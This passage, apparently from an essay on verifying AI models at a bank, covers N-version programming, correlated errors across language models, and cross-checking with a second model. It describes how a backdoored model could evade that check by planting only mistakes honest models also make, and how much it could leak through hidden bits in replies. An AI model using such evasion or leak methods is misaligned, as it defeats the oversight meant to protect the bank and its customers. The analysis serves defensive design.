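| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |

Many of the AI programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. In 87 of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language didn't remove the overlap either.

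Voting still helped considerably. Individual programs failed an average of 387 tests in a million, while groups of three that followed the majority failed an average of 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group only 419. A group of three fails only when at least two of its members do, so voting removes failures that occur in only one program and leaves the shared ones. This is encouraging for a bank that suspects one of its three models, provided that neither of the other two shares the flaw.

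Knight and Leveson likewise concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. A bank would struggle to measure how much less reliable, because by the 3/p rule for clean tests, it would need about three million tests without a joint failure to be 95 per cent confident that two programs fail together less than once in a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the even higher reliability that life-critical systems need.

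### Common mistakes as cover

Wheeler argued that Knight and Leveson's result does not undermine double compilation. The students made the same mistakes by accident, whereas changes like Thompson's take clever programming and are extremely unlikely to appear in an unrelated compiler by chance. The same reasoning applies to an elaborate backdoor in a program. If one version of a login page accepts a secret password and the other does not, running both reveals the difference as soon as someone tries that password.

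A saboteur can avoid this by planting only mistakes that honest models also make. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* compared scripts that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini wrote from the same three requests. The scripts contained 17 kinds of flaw, of which nine appeared in code from all three products and 14 in code from at least two. If a compromised model planted one of those nine, an honest second model might well make the same mistake, and the bank would take their agreement as a sign that the code was sound.

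The overlap figures are rough because each product wrote one script per request and the researchers did not confirm the flaws by hand. They relied on an AI reviewer that could report at most five flaws per script, and it reported five for each of the nine scripts. Copilot has also relied largely on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, so two of the three products may have used closely related models.

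A saboteur limited to common mistakes also achieves less. If an uncompromised model would probably have left the same check out of the same program, the compromise adds little to the bank's risk. A compromised model does harm mainly by making the mistake more often, or by making it in the program where it matters most.

### Choosing a second model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

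*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 forecasting questions. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture as causes. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

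Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept a share

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each approve 5 per cent of the false invoices they see. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.25 per cent. Using linear probes, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between families. At those values, both models would approve 2.0 per cent of the false invoices if they came from the same family and 1.5 per cent if they came from different families. A second model helps, but an honest one from another family is only slightly better than one from the same family.

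Their measurements on 15 open-weight models agree with this. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often than pairs from the same family (8.9 per cent against 9.8). With another kind, they did so slightly more often (8.9 per cent against 8.4). Adding more models may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

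They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The bank could ask both models whether a contract contains a penalty clause and, separately, whether it contains none. If both models say yes to both questions, each must have given one wrong answer. The check misses errors when both models' wrong answers are consistent across the two questions, though, and a saboteur would presumably train a model to be consistent.

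All these figures concern accidental mistakes. For backdoors, the origin of the second model matters much more, because a trigger planted in one model could also work on every model derived from it. The bank should therefore choose a second model with a different developer and different original weights. Separate origins can be hard to verify. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A bank could run a similar comparison on its own candidates and reject any pair whose wrong answers match too closely.

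Even two unrelated developers may have trained their models on the same poisoned web pages. For a narrow job, the bank can avoid this by building the second system itself. Like Wheeler's T, it doesn't have to be good enough to replace the first. The bank could train a small classifier on its own past letters and send a letter to an employee whenever the two systems disagree. If each system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, they disagree on at most 10 per cent of letters. At 10,000 letters a day, employees would check up to 1,000, which would take about 17 hours at one minute each.

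Requiring two models to agree also limits how much a compromised one can leak. Suppose the tooling sends one of sixteen fixed replies only when both models pick it, and otherwise an employee who hasn't seen their choices answers. The compromised model can then only agree or disagree with the other. If it disagrees in the usual 10 per cent of cases to avoid suspicion, it can leak at most 0.47 bits per reply, compared with four if it chose the reply alone, and only to an outsider who can tell when an employee answered. This protection doesn't work for free text, because two honest drafts almost never match.

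### Three deployments compared

The comparison below assumes 10,000 letters or replies a day. Each reply from the assistant has 300 tokens, with one hidden bit per token. The coding agent writes 1,000 lines a day of code that visitors' browsers download, with ten hidden bits in each line.

| | Classifier with four labels | Assistant drafting customer replies | Coding agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|---|
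| Permitted actions | Choose one of four queues | Read the customer's account and write a reply for an employee to approve | Read and change files, and run almost any program |
| Bits a day that outsiders could see | Up to 20,000, but nothing secret to send | About 3 million | About 10,000 in published code, or 8.6 trillion over an open 100-megabit connection |
| Worst sabotage | Hiding a fraud report in the wrong queue | Telling a customer that a payment to a fraudster is safe | Giving an outsider access to the customer database |
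| How fully the bank can check the work | Almost fully, with a second classifier on every letter and employees for disagreements | Facts and figures against its records, but advice and omissions only in part | Chosen properties by proof and known flaws by scanner, with reviewers for the rest |

For the classifier, the strong claim is nearly true. Suppose a backdoor makes the model misfile every fraud report on a certain date. If the bank's own classifier labels 95 per cent of them correctly, the tooling holds those for an employee because the two labels differ, and the employee should soon notice that one system has stopped recognising fraud. About one fraud report in 20 would still be misfiled. The bank also needs someone else's weights least for this job, since it could probably train a good enough classifier itself.

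The reply assistant is riskier because it can read secrets and write free text. The employee who approves its drafts may catch bad advice but won't see information hidden in the wording. The bank could split the job between two assistants. One would write freely about mortgages or opening hours without access to any account, and the other would read accounts but choose only from fixed replies. Employees would then have to write any letter that needs both account details and free text, such as an explanation of why a particular customer's payment failed.

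For the coding agent, closing the network connection reduces leaks the most, cutting the daily maximum by a factor of more than 800 million, but it does nothing about flaws in the code. A second version of all the code would cost much less than it did in 1986, because AI can write it, but the bank would have to run both versions and make every later change twice. Knight and Leveson expected that most projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions. The bank could do this for the code that calculates interest or checks payment limits, where the specification determines the right answer. Its own engineers could write the code that creates password-reset links, which is short and can't be checked by comparing outputs.
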